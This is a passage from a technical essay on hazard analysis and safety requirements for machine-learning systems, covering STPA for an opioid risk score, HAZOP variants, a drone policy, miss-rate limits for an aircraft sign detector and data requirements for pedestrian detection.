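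A test of the model would be less likely to suggest the "given" entry than any other. Scores that are too high or too low have their own entries, so this one presumably also covers correct scores, which can still lead a doctor to drop a patient.

The team found 13 unsafe control actions, four in the patient-care loop and nine in the development loop. Most of the published entries list hazard numbers with no context, so another team would have to guess what the analysts meant.

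STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists. For example, a doctor who knows the patient may well ignore a misleading score, but analysts do not count on this.

### Loss scenarios and requirements

In the fourth step, the analysts use the unsafe control actions and the control structure to identify loss scenarios, from which they derive more detailed requirements. These scenarios include reasons a controller would give an unsafe command and ways a safe command could fail to take effect.

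In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces how a false touchdown signal can lead to an unsafe control action in a spacecraft like Mars Polar Lander. The signal is faulty feedback that gives the computer a wrong process model, and the computer then takes the unsafe action of shutting down the engines. When the controller is a person, analysts look for somewhat different causes. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. For its human operators, they describe looking for missing, late or unclear feedback, a mistaken mental model of the robot, and errors in written procedures or spoken instructions.

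This step probably depends more on imagination than the others, and beginners can get stuck. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to guide beginners and partly to help reviewers check for gaps.

The following scenario for the risk score is invented, because Jatho and colleagues do not write one out. A woman with chronic pain loses her health insurance and starts paying cash for the opioid she has taken for years. The model treats cash payment as a sign of misuse, and her score jumps. (The team's notes mention payment method as a reason poor people may get higher scores.) Her doctor sees the score but not the reason for it, and he knows that the programme tracks how many high-scoring patients he treats. He stops prescribing, and she buys pills from a dealer and dies of an overdose.

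The loss is a death, the hazard is abandonment and the unsafe control action is a score that is too high. An analyst could derive these requirements from the scenario:

- A change in how a patient pays must not, by itself, move the patient into the high-risk range.
- The doctor must be able to see what raised a score.
- The programme must not count a patient against a doctor who has recorded a good reason for the treatment.
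- If a doctor stops prescribing, someone must arrange for the patient's care to continue.

Only the first requirement is about the model. Developers could test it by changing the payment field in stored records and recalculating the scores. Meeting it might reduce the model's accuracy if cash payment does help predict misuse. The other three concern the doctor's screen and the programme's rules. Each of the four requirements can be traced back to the death it is meant to prevent, which is useful if someone later proposes to drop it.

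The requirements usually add new controllers, which also need analysing. Hong and colleagues added a monitoring dashboard to their trail chatbot and then ran the last two steps on it. Nothing in the design ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard regularly, or would keep paying attention after too many alerts, so they concluded that the dashboard needed explicit procedures around it.

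### What the analysis of the risk score found

The most important finding is that the score is designed to minimise diversion (the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs), while the programmes' goal is to prevent addiction and overdose. Using diversion as a proxy assumes that reducing it will reduce deaths. The analysis suggests that deaths could instead rise, because patients who cannot get a drug from a doctor may get a more dangerous one elsewhere.

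The national figures are consistent with this account. As states adopted the programmes, diversion and opioid prescribing fell markedly, while the overall rate of overdose deaths rose. But this is only a correlation over time, and other changes, such as the spread of illegally made fentanyl, could explain much of the rise in deaths. The team also had to infer the score's target from public documents, some of which describe key variables as predictive of unintentional overdose death. The mismatch is therefore a little less certain than the paper suggests.

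The mismatch was also already known, as Jatho and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that STPA revealed it in the first steps, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team had read some of the earlier research before it began. Establishing how often hazard analysis finds something new would need better evidence than this case.

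The second finding by Jatho and colleagues concerns doctors and pharmacists. A programme that adds up the scores of each doctor's patients puts pressure on the doctor that affects decisions about individual patients. A doctor may refuse a patient the most effective treatment to protect the doctor's own rating. Jatho and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The control structure makes the mechanism easy to see, because doctors use the scores to learn about their patients while others use the same scores to learn about the doctors. The analysis shows that this could happen but does not estimate how often it does.

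The third finding is that the score makes many errors. The team takes its figures from the economist A. E. Kilby, who tested models built on the same kinds of data as the most widely used scores. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and that 1% contained 37% of all true positives.

With these figures, the top 1% of 100,000 patients is 1,000 people, of whom 110 are true positives and 890 are false positives. The 110 are 37% of all actual positives, who number about 297, so the cut-off misses about 187. In the terms used for the pedestrian detector, precision is 11% and recall is 37%, though accuracy is still about 98.9%.

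A patient in the top 1% is about 37 times as likely to be a true positive as a patient picked at random, so the score is informative. The 890 false alarms may do little harm if a high score leads a doctor to ask a few careful questions, but if it leads the doctor to end the treatment, eight or nine people could lose their care for every one the score correctly identifies. Jatho and colleagues conclude that those responsible should look at how often the system enters each hazardous state and design its surroundings to compensate. A numerical target for the model would also have to account for those surroundings.

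### The development team as a controller

STPA was designed for systems in operation, where commands pass between machines and people. Many of a model's faults come from decisions made during development, so Jatho and colleagues draw a second control structure in which the development team is the controller and its decisions about data and modelling are the control actions.

They developed this idea furthest in a study of facial recognition in criminal investigations. One side of their control structure covers how police use the system and the other covers how it is developed, with the facial-recognition algorithm at the bottom of both. The development side has three controlled processes: framing the problem and choosing data; modelling; and deployment, observation and audit. They identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

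The four types carry over naturally to development decisions. A team may withhold a control action by defining success without accounting for harm to innocent people. It may give one that creates hazards, such as regular updates to the photo database that also let in mislabelled or tampered pictures. It may act too late, for example by defining the problem after building the model. It may set the threshold for raising an alert too low, which leads to alarm fatigue, or too high, so that nobody corrects the problem.

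The paper does give a loss scenario here, though in pieces. The team's success metrics ignore the harm of accusing the wrong person. The results shown to investigators also don't make the system's weaknesses clear, so an investigator trusts them too much. The system then returns someone who closely resembles the suspect, and a witness wrongly confirms the match. A judge issues a warrant, and the police arrest an innocent person. An analyst can trace this loss of justice back to a meeting where developers chose their metrics.

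The same case shows why a high component metric may give little assurance of safety. If the police ran a system with 99.9% accuracy on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. Even if accuracy is above 99% for every demographic group, error rates can differ widely between groups. If one group had 99.0% accuracy and another had 99.9%, the first would have ten times the error rate.

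One drawback of treating decisions as commands is that some decisions affect almost every hazard. In the prescription analysis, the choices of objective function, dataset and features are each linked to every hazard except a leaked score. These links are correct, but they don't help developers choose a dataset. The facial-recognition tables are more useful because many of their entries include a sentence explaining what would go wrong. Finding particular faults in the data requires more detailed questions.

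### What other techniques ask

Safety engineers still use several methods of hazard analysis that predate STPA. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each component, ask how it could fail and work out the effects. In fault tree analysis, they instead start from an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) comes from the chemical industry. A team of experts goes through the design part by part and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "late" or "part of" with attributes such as flow, to find ways the plant could depart from what its designers intended. For each deviation, they look for causes, consequences and possible remedies.

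Here is the sort of question each method would raise about the risk score. The questions are invented.

| Method | Starting point | Question |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A component | What does the doctor see if the scoring server fails? |
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | Which failures together could let a patient receive a fatal dose? |
| HAZOP | A part of the design and its intended behaviour | What if pharmacy records arrive late, or only some of them arrive? |
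| STPA | A command and its context | When would even a correct score put a patient in danger? |

A 2018 presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, sorts the methods by the scenarios they cover. It assigns FMEA to scenarios that are unreliable but not unsafe. It lists fault trees, HAZOP and STPA as covering scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe, and only STPA as covering those that are unsafe even though nothing has failed. Leveson's 2013 *STPA Primer* similarly claims that STPA identifies a larger set of causes, many of which involve no failure.

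This classification seems to understate slightly what HAZOP can find. Information can arrive late because two working components are badly matched, and a HAZOP team applying the guide word "late" could find that. The method's limitation is its assumption that problems arise only when something departs from the design intent. A score that predicts diversion as its designers wanted does not depart from that intent. What HAZOP finds therefore depends heavily on how the team states the intent. If the team writes "prevent overdoses" instead of "predict diversion", it could also find the mismatch between the score and that goal.

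Stefanakos and colleagues analysed their X-ray robot with both STPA and SHARD, a version of HAZOP made for software. SHARD's five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) are almost the same as STPA's types of unsafe control action. They differ mostly in what analysts apply them to. The team used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations in the robot's workflow, and STPA to look for unsafe actions arising from how people interact with the robot.

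STPA also does not give the expected frequency of an unwanted event, so a team that must meet a numerical safety target needs another method alongside it. Engineers can calculate that frequency by putting probabilities into a fault tree, if they know the failure rates.

### HAZOP at three levels

Neither HAZOP nor STPA was designed for learned components. A HAZOP team treats a trained network as a single box that can give a wrong output, but the causes lie in its training. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by repeating the analysis at three levels. The paper uses HAZOP partly because it is easier to carry out and explain than STPA. Its example is an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and an object-detection network.

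Analysis at the system level is close to ordinary HAZOP. In the flow of data from the camera to the network, for example, the deviation "no action" can let currents push the robot onto an erratic path. A possible cause is a gap in the camera data, and the remedies include a second guidance system based on sound and a rule to keep a safe distance when uncertain.

At the second level, the parts are stages in the model's development, such as collecting data, labelling and choosing training settings. A wrong label may lead to low prediction accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard, because a mislabelled picture cannot damage anything until the robot acts on the model trained on it. They also adapt the guide words, so that "less" refers to too little data instead of too little water, and add "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

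The third level is the inside of the network, where the parts are layers or groups of layers. The published entries at this level are closer to general advice than to hazard analysis. For example, if features are imprecise because the network has too few layers, the remedy is a deeper network. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to skip this level if they have dealt with all the hazards at the higher levels, on the reasonable assumption that remedies are easier at those levels.

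The method depends on the links between levels, because an analyst has to identify which prediction errors would send the robot off course. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so that "no localisation" during development might explain "no action" in the water. They admit this works only in the ideal case, since experts choose guide words subjectively. They also suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches a probability to each causal link. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and Qi and colleagues describe using such a network in practice as an open challenge.

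### STPA for a learned policy

Systems trained by reinforcement learning are harder to analyse. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error to maximise reward. A conventional drone has separate modules for planning a route and controlling the motors, so an analyst can diagram the commands that pass between them. A learned policy may turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no internal step that an analyst can identify as a command to avoid a tree.

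In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace the control structure with a timeline. They trained a policy in simulation to fly a delivery drone through a forest. They then divided the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and planned a separate evaluation for each phase. Training still covers the whole flight, so that the policy can learn behaviour that spans several phases. They treat obstacle avoidance as a control action, which is unsafe if the drone fails to avoid an obstacle, avoids one that isn't there, or reacts too late or too weakly.

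The search for loss scenarios also changes, because the analysts disturb the policy and record when it fails instead of reasoning from a diagram. The disturbances can include noisy sensors, slow motors and fog. The published example varies the wind and the arrangement of trees. With one tree, the drone succeeded in 100% of flights in still air, 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90%.

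By starting from hazards, the team found a problem that the success rate did not show. One of the team's constraints required the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. All 20 flights past the single tree in still air succeeded, but the drone still broke this constraint, entering a hazardous state without suffering a loss.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. This is hard to reconcile with their own constraint, which the drone broke even without wind. Twenty flights are also very few. Even if all 20 had succeeded, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14% at the 95% confidence level.

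The last part of the method feeds the results back into training. The team added training stages with progressively stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but has not yet published the results of these changes. The method now closely resembles the metric-driven loop, with metrics derived from hazards and a separate score for each condition, but it leaves out most of the control structure. For example, the published analysis includes no operator who could enforce the wind limit by keeping the drone on the ground.

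## Setting the performance a model must reach

Hazard analysis gives engineers requirements in words, such as "the component must find people near the crossing". No detector finds everyone, so developers also need a number for how many misses the system can tolerate.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive such a number, using the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the scene, and a neural network checks each image for "no entry" signs. The system alerts the pilots if they are approaching a prohibited area. It can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

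### From severity to a limit on missed signs

A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on how often a harmful failure may occur, and engineers set it according to how severe the failure's effects are. In Pai's example, a missing or false alert counts as minor, the category for failures that slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase the crew's workload. The limit for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one failure per thousand flight hours.

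An aircraft that passes a no-entry sign could end up on a road, but this rating is low because the pilots have to look for signs themselves and the alert matters only if they are distracted. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a paper on a closely related system, also treats failures as minor when the pilot remains responsible for watching the surroundings. The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics presented the same classifier as a case study, which shows how the rating changes with the way the aircraft uses the network. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level from A, for failures with catastrophic effects, to E, for those with none. The classifier gets level D if it only assists the pilot, C if it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and A or B if it guides an aircraft that taxis autonomously. The limit on the failure rate is also lower when the effects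 are more severe, so developers need to know who else is watching for signs before they can determine how good the network must be.

Pai divides the limit among the parts of the system with a fault tree. The top event is a malfunction of the alert. This can happen because the cockpit warning system displays the alert wrongly or because the braking controller sends it the wrong signal. The controller may do this because its hardware fails or because the sign detector gives it a wrong answer. The detector can report a sign that isn't there or fail to report one that is. Any one of these causes is enough to produce the top event, so when their probabilities are small, they roughly add up, and the total has to stay within the limit.

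The detector's share is 4×10⁻⁴ per flight, or 10⁻⁴ per hour over an average flight of four hours, which is a tenth of the limit for the whole alert. An aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight on average, so the analysis halves the per-flight figure to 2×10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign while taxiing to the runway and one while taxiing from it.

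Including a neural network in a fault tree is unconventional because engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware, which can break down at random. Software either always fails on a given input or never does, so they control its errors through a rigorous development process. A trained network that has stopped learning behaves like software in this respect, but Pai argues that it can still be given a failure probability because its inputs vary. If the network gets 3% of the images it meets in service wrong, it has a 3% probability of failure per image. This is the same sum as for test error, except that the shares are those found in use. The probability is therefore only as trustworthy as the description of the operating domain, and it changes if conditions drift.

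### Twelve chances to see a sign

The system does not have to detect the sign in every image. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 30 knots covers 15.4 metres per second, and the network must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. If the pilots take 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. Pai uses 12 images per sign, which fits a rate of about ten images a second.

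The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Suppose that every image has the same chance p of a miss and that misses are independent. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

chance of missing the sign = sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

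C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images are the misses. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7×10⁻⁵. The other terms bring the total to about 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The system would reach the limit at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 on test data (a recall of at least 0.9) and treats 0.124 as the maximum true rate in use.

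A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000, mostly because of the confirmation rule. Applying the same formula to other rules shows how strongly the requirement on the network depends on the choice of rule.

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
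| 12 | 0.0017% |

(Pai solves the equation with a chart and gives a range of about 8.7% to 17.7% for rules that need between seven detections and five. Both ends are slightly too lenient.)

If a single detection were enough, the network could be allowed to miss the sign in almost half of all images. Engineers could relax the requirement on the network that far by changing one number in ordinary code, without retraining, but false alarms would increase. Suppose a network wrongly detects a sign in 1% of the images that contain none, and that these errors are independent. Requiring one detection would then raise a false alarm in 11% of 12-image sequences without a sign, while requiring six would do so in fewer than one in a billion.

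Pai's derivation leaves out false alarms, so nothing in it would stop an engineer from choosing a single detection. He assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a no-entry sign, and he analyses only taxi operations in which there is a sign to find. But a false alert is also a malfunction, and the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour has to cover both false and missed alerts. Aircraft also spend most of their taxiing time away from no-entry signs, so the network has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a sign. Pai acknowledges that omitting false alarms makes his requirements too optimistic, and he suggests a model with more than two outcomes as a remedy.

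### How many images the test needs

The ceiling of 0.124 applies to the network's true miss rate, which a test can only estimate. To decide how large the test must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory that limits how far an average over a sample is likely to fall from the true average. If δ is the acceptable chance that the measured and true rates differ by more than ε, the number of independent samples must be at least:

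n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The gap between the required rate and the ceiling is 0.124 − 0.1 = 0.024. As a safety margin, Pai sets the allowed error, ε, to half of this, 0.012, and sets δ to 0.001. The formula then gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples after rounding up. If a network misses 10% of that many images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, which is under the 12.4% ceiling.

This number is conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, and with the same ε and δ it would need only about 6,800 samples. Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of samples needed.

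Both figures are numbers of independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Twelve images from one approach show the same sign in the same light and weather, so they carry much less information than 12 images of different signs. In the extreme case where the network treats all 12 images from an approach alike, 26,393 images are equivalent to about 2,200 independent samples.

### When misses come together

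The same similarity between images undermines the binomial calculation, which assumes independence. Pai acknowledges that his system violates this assumption. The images come from a continuous video, and the network has no memory, so it tends to give similar images similar answers. Its misses can therefore cluster, as a pedestrian detector's can.

Pai does not calculate how much this matters, but his formula makes the calculation easy. The four hypothetical networks in this table each miss 10% of images overall.

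| How the misses fall | Signs the system misses | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.005% | A quarter |
| The network misses 1 sign in 100 in every image, and its other misses are independent | 1.0% | 50 times |
| The network misses 1 sign in 10 in half of the images, and its other misses are independent | 3.9% | About 190 times |
| The network misses 1 sign in 10 in every image and makes no other misses | 10% | 500 times |

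All four networks have a recall of 0.9 and meet the per-image requirement. In the second row, nearly all the risk comes from the one sign that the network never detects, even though the miss rate for the other 99 signs is about 9.1%. The third row shows that a network can exceed the limit by a wide margin even if it detects every sign in at least some images.

Raising recall may not bring the system within its limit on missed signs. Suppose a network detects 99 in 100 signs every time and never detects the other one. Its recall is 0.99, far above the requirement, but the system misses 50 times as many signs as the limit allows. If a network has a recall of 0.9 and its misses are otherwise independent, it meets the limit only if fewer than about 1 in 6,700 signs go undetected every time.

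Assuming independence also makes the requirement on the network insensitive to the safety objective. If an autonomous aircraft needed a limit a hundred times stricter, at 2×10⁻⁶ per sign, the formula would still allow a miss rate of about 6% per image, half the original ceiling. A calculation in which halving the miss rate makes the system a hundred times safer is suspect, because in practice the remaining misses are likely to be the ones that cluster.

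Pai replies that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with dependent data, meaning realistic sequences of images. One requirement is that the whole detector's chance of failing to confirm a sign must be below 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. He also argues that a network that misses at random lies between a perfect network and one that fails systematically. He concludes that the requirements are the minimum the system needs and that they meet the safety objective by construction.

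The reply holds for the list as a whole. A network that never detects one sign in 100 would fail the per-sign requirement if tested on enough real approaches. But meeting the per-image requirement guarantees the safety objective only if misses are independent. A contractor given only the recall figure could deliver a network that exceeds it and is still unsafe. Both the per-sign requirement and per-image recall therefore have to be tested.

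Another of Pai's requirements comes closer to addressing clusters of misses. It limits the share of misses in a 12-image sequence to 0.187, the mean plus one standard deviation in the binomial model. A sign that the network misses in every image would break this limit. Taken literally, though, the limit makes three misses out of 12 too many, and a network with independent misses at exactly the permitted rate would break it in about one sequence in nine. It isn't clear how a tester should apply the requirement.

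Testing per sign requires many approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, a team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, or about 34,500 at the 99.9% level that Pai chose for the per-image test. A network with independent misses at a rate of 0.1 meets the limit easily, but it would have only about a 47% chance of getting through 15,000 approaches without a failure. Collecting 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches would supply the 26,393 images, but even if the system confirmed every sign, that test could only rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about seven times the limit.

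### An earlier analysis of the same system

Pai adapted his example from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues' *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). According to Pai, they required five detections instead of six and calculated a maximum miss rate of 0.19 using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. He considers their justification for these choices weak but notes that they acknowledged the binomial distribution would be more precise.

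Most of the difference between the ceilings of 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the confirmation rule. With five detections, Pai's formula would allow 0.172. At 0.19, the formula gives a chance of about 4×10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, twice the limit. A network that missed 15% of images would meet the 0.19 ceiling but not the 0.124 one, even though both analyses aim at the same level of safety. A required recall therefore means little without the rule that turns detections into an alert.

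Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. He points out that the alert can be missing because the network has not recognised the sign, even when the braking and warning systems are working and available. This is another case in which the system is unsafe although no equipment has broken. Pai keeps the earlier probability budget for ease of comparison, so the correction does not change the numbers.

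Engineers have begun to write probabilistic requirements for other learned systems in aircraft. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues assess a runway alignment system at several levels to find failure conditions that arise from machine learning itself. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) covers a perception system for taxiing, take-off and landing that combines learned and traditional sensors. The industrial partner supplied 21 requirements, 19 of them probabilistic. The researchers translated all 21 from structured English into formal logic, and the partner could then check them against a mathematical model of the system. This helps engineers state a requirement precisely, but they still have to work out the right probability.

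Pai found no official guidance on how to derive a requirement on a model from a safety objective, and he criticises the European regulator's 2024 concept paper for not explaining this. The criticism may be out of date, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a June 2026 edition of the concept paper.

### Requirements for performance and robustness

The AMLAS guide by Hawkins and colleagues covers a wider range of systems than Pai's method but includes less of the mathematics. Engineers begin with a safety requirement that contains no machine-learning metric. In the guide's example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The requirement would be the same if the engineers chose a different technology.

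The engineers then translate this into terms that a developer can test. "Correct position" means that the box the model draws around a person is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. More detailed requirements state that the model must place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position and identify whether anyone is in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

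Developers using AMLAS must always set robustness requirements too. A model is robust if it performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. In the example, the model has to work in all the lighting conditions the car will meet and detect people whatever their pose. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for these requirements by listing the ways inputs can vary, such as differences between people, effects of the weather and known weaknesses of the sensors.

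The guide gives the figure of 0.93 only to show the form of a requirement and does not derive it. Accuracy would also be a risky choice if few of the images contain a person, as it was for the pedestrian detector. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and recommend weighing false positives against false negatives. They add that errors of the same kind can differ in severity. For instance, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph. Pai complains that other work on pedestrian detection justifies its choice of metrics but gives little explanation of how the values follow from safety objectives.

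AMLAS describes how engineers can check a requirement before anyone builds the model. Besides asking experts to review it, they can simulate a system that meets the requirement exactly and see whether it behaves safely. To expose the problem with clustered misses, an engineer could simulate two detectors with a recall of 0.9, one with scattered misses and one that never detects certain people, and compare how often the car fails to stop. If the car is safe only with the first detector, the recall requirement is incomplete.

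Pai's requirements do not yet cover robustness, but he proposes to count failures caused by unusual inputs in the overall miss rate. The ceiling of 0.124 would then cover both these failures and ordinary mistakes. AMLAS instead uses separate requirements for each condition. A single limit is simpler, but fog or snow usually lasts for a whole approach, so it tends to make the network miss a sign in many of the 12 images. Separate requirements are more likely to catch these repeated misses.

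An experiment on road signs suggests that the effect of weather could be large. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test images and 32.6% after the researchers added synthetic snow.

Suppose Pai's aircraft used a network with these two miss rates, and that it was snowing at one sign in 20. The overall miss rate would be about 4.8% per image, less than half of what Pai's requirement allows. Even if misses were independent within each approach, the system would miss about 6% of the signs in snow. That is 0.3% of all signs, or about 15 times the per-sign limit. These figures are only an illustration, because the stop-sign network had a different task and the snow was artificial, but they show that a network could easily meet the per-image requirement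 and still fail the per-sign one because of a single kind of weather.

Sahu and Carlan's process helps testers find data that reveal a model's weaknesses. The tester chooses a measure of data quality, adds data until the measure reaches its target, and checks whether the model does worse on the added data. If it does, the new data have exposed a weakness. The process was not meant to derive a limit, and it assumes that someone has already derived the targets from the system's safety requirements.

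That derivation can be harder than it was for the aircraft. Sahu and Carlan also tested a network that marks which pixels in an image belong to a railway track. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all classes of object. Synthetic fog reduced the score from 57.68% to 43.87%. The score does not show whether the errors are ragged edges along the rails or a missing stretch of track, which might matter more. Pai could work out from the number of detections when the system would raise an alert, but an average over pixels does not show what the train would do. Engineers would first have to define a failure that matters to the train, such as losing the track ahead for longer than is safe.

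Engineers also cannot use scores from deliberately difficult data as failure rates. In another test, Sahu and Carlan altered the stop-sign images to produce combinations of internal network activity that the original test data had not covered, and the network missed 98.33% of the signs. Such a result can point to a weakness, but Pai's calculation depends on how often the aircraft will meet each condition.

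## Finding the data problems that matter for safety

Developers can measure how often a network misses signs in snow only if someone has collected pictures of signs in snow, and they need such pictures to train the network too. They therefore spend much of their time repairing data, and the faults they repair depend on what prompts them to look.

A metric-driven team groups the model's errors on held-out data and works on the problems whose repair would most reduce the average error, such as wrong labels, classes with too few examples or conditions that the data barely cover. These repairs can be very effective. Hawkins and colleagues mention a case in which three specialists had labelled retinal scans by majority vote, and the same model's errors fell by 30% when the same specialists adjudicated the labels instead. They also describe a team that notices a higher failure rate in bright sunlight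 and collects more sunny pictures.

This approach misses faults that the training and held-out data share because they come from one collection. If nobody photographed a crossing in fog, the test data contain no fog either, and no test error will reveal the gap. A hazard-driven team starts with a loss scenario and asks which missing or wrong data could contribute to it. If the scenario is a car failing to stop because its detector misses someone in fog, the team will check for foggy pictures however good the test score is.

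### Data requirements for a pedestrian crossing

The AMLAS guide groups data requirements under four headings. Relevant data match the conditions in which the system will operate, and complete data cover the ways those conditions vary. Accurate data have correct labels and measurements. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class and of each feature that matters, such as a patient's sex.

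Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derived requirements under these headings for a self-driving car on British roads in daylight. They began with a requirement for the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived a requirement that the detector identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, which the AMLAS guide also uses as an example. The detector may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must also work throughout the operating domain and cope with defined failures of other components.

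The team chose 50 metres as the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road. They define comfortable braking as slowing by 20 km/h per second, which would stop the car in three seconds and about 25 metres. The other 25 metres are presumably a margin for deciding to brake, though the paper does not explain them.

The team used these requirements to derive 14 more for the data, then checked those 14 against JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The table shows eight of them.

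| Heading | Requirement on the data | What the team found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Crossings are of types found on UK roads | No British footage and no pelican crossings |
| Relevant | Pedestrians are of types who may use UK crossings | Children, but no people with disabilities and nobody with an umbrella |
| Relevant | The camera's position is representative of the car's | Close enough (below the mirror instead of above it) |
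| Complete | A sufficient range of environmental conditions | Rain and snow, but no fog |
| Complete | A sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Most pedestrians are very close to the car |
| Complete | Examples of the effects of known system failures | None |
| Accurate | Every pedestrian has a correct label | No information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balanced | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | Little information or control |

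The distance requirement best shows how analysing a hazard can reveal a fault in the data. The detector has to recognise people 50 metres away so that the car has room to stop. People look small in the picture at that distance, so the data must include examples of them, but JAAD contains few. A test on held-out JAAD videos would mostly measure how well the detector finds people so close that the car should already have begun to brake.

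The network that Gauerhof and colleagues trained on JAAD did much worse on pedestrians who appeared small in the image. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates, was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, but 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels and 8% for those between 100 and 200. For the smallest group, it rose to 62% when more than three quarters of the person was hidden. A team could improve the overall figure by improving detection of nearby pedestrians, which would do little to reduce the hazard.

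Splitting a score by condition can also mislead. The snow images show snow lying on the ground but none falling. In these images, the miss rate for the smallest group was 39%, lower than the 47% in the data as a whole, so a developer might conclude that snow was harmless. A developer who had listed the kinds of weather the car must handle would be more likely to notice that falling snow was missing.

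The accuracy requirements cover the boxes that labellers draw around pedestrians. Each box must contain the whole person and stay within the same 10% margin that AMLAS sets for the model's boxes. If a labeller leaves out an arm, the detector can appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it does not. A missing label is worse because it trains the network to ignore a person, and a test with the same omission then counts ignoring that person as correct.

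Balanced data matters in medicine too. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure, which was trained on data that came 93.6% from men. If such a model found 90% of cases in men and 50% in women, its recall would be 87% on test data with the same mix, but 70% in a hospital where half the cases are women.

Gauerhof and colleagues judged only two of the 14 requirements clearly satisfied, those on image format and camera position. They suggest synthetic images for some of the gaps, but would prefer new footage of British crossings. They did not find the result surprising, and an experienced developer might have spotted many of the gaps by watching the videos. The requirements also give no number for "sufficient range", and choosing one is hard. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather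 and eight degrees of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, but require developers to justify them. Loss scenarios help a team decide which gaps to fill first.

### Sepsis alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis. The model regularly uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

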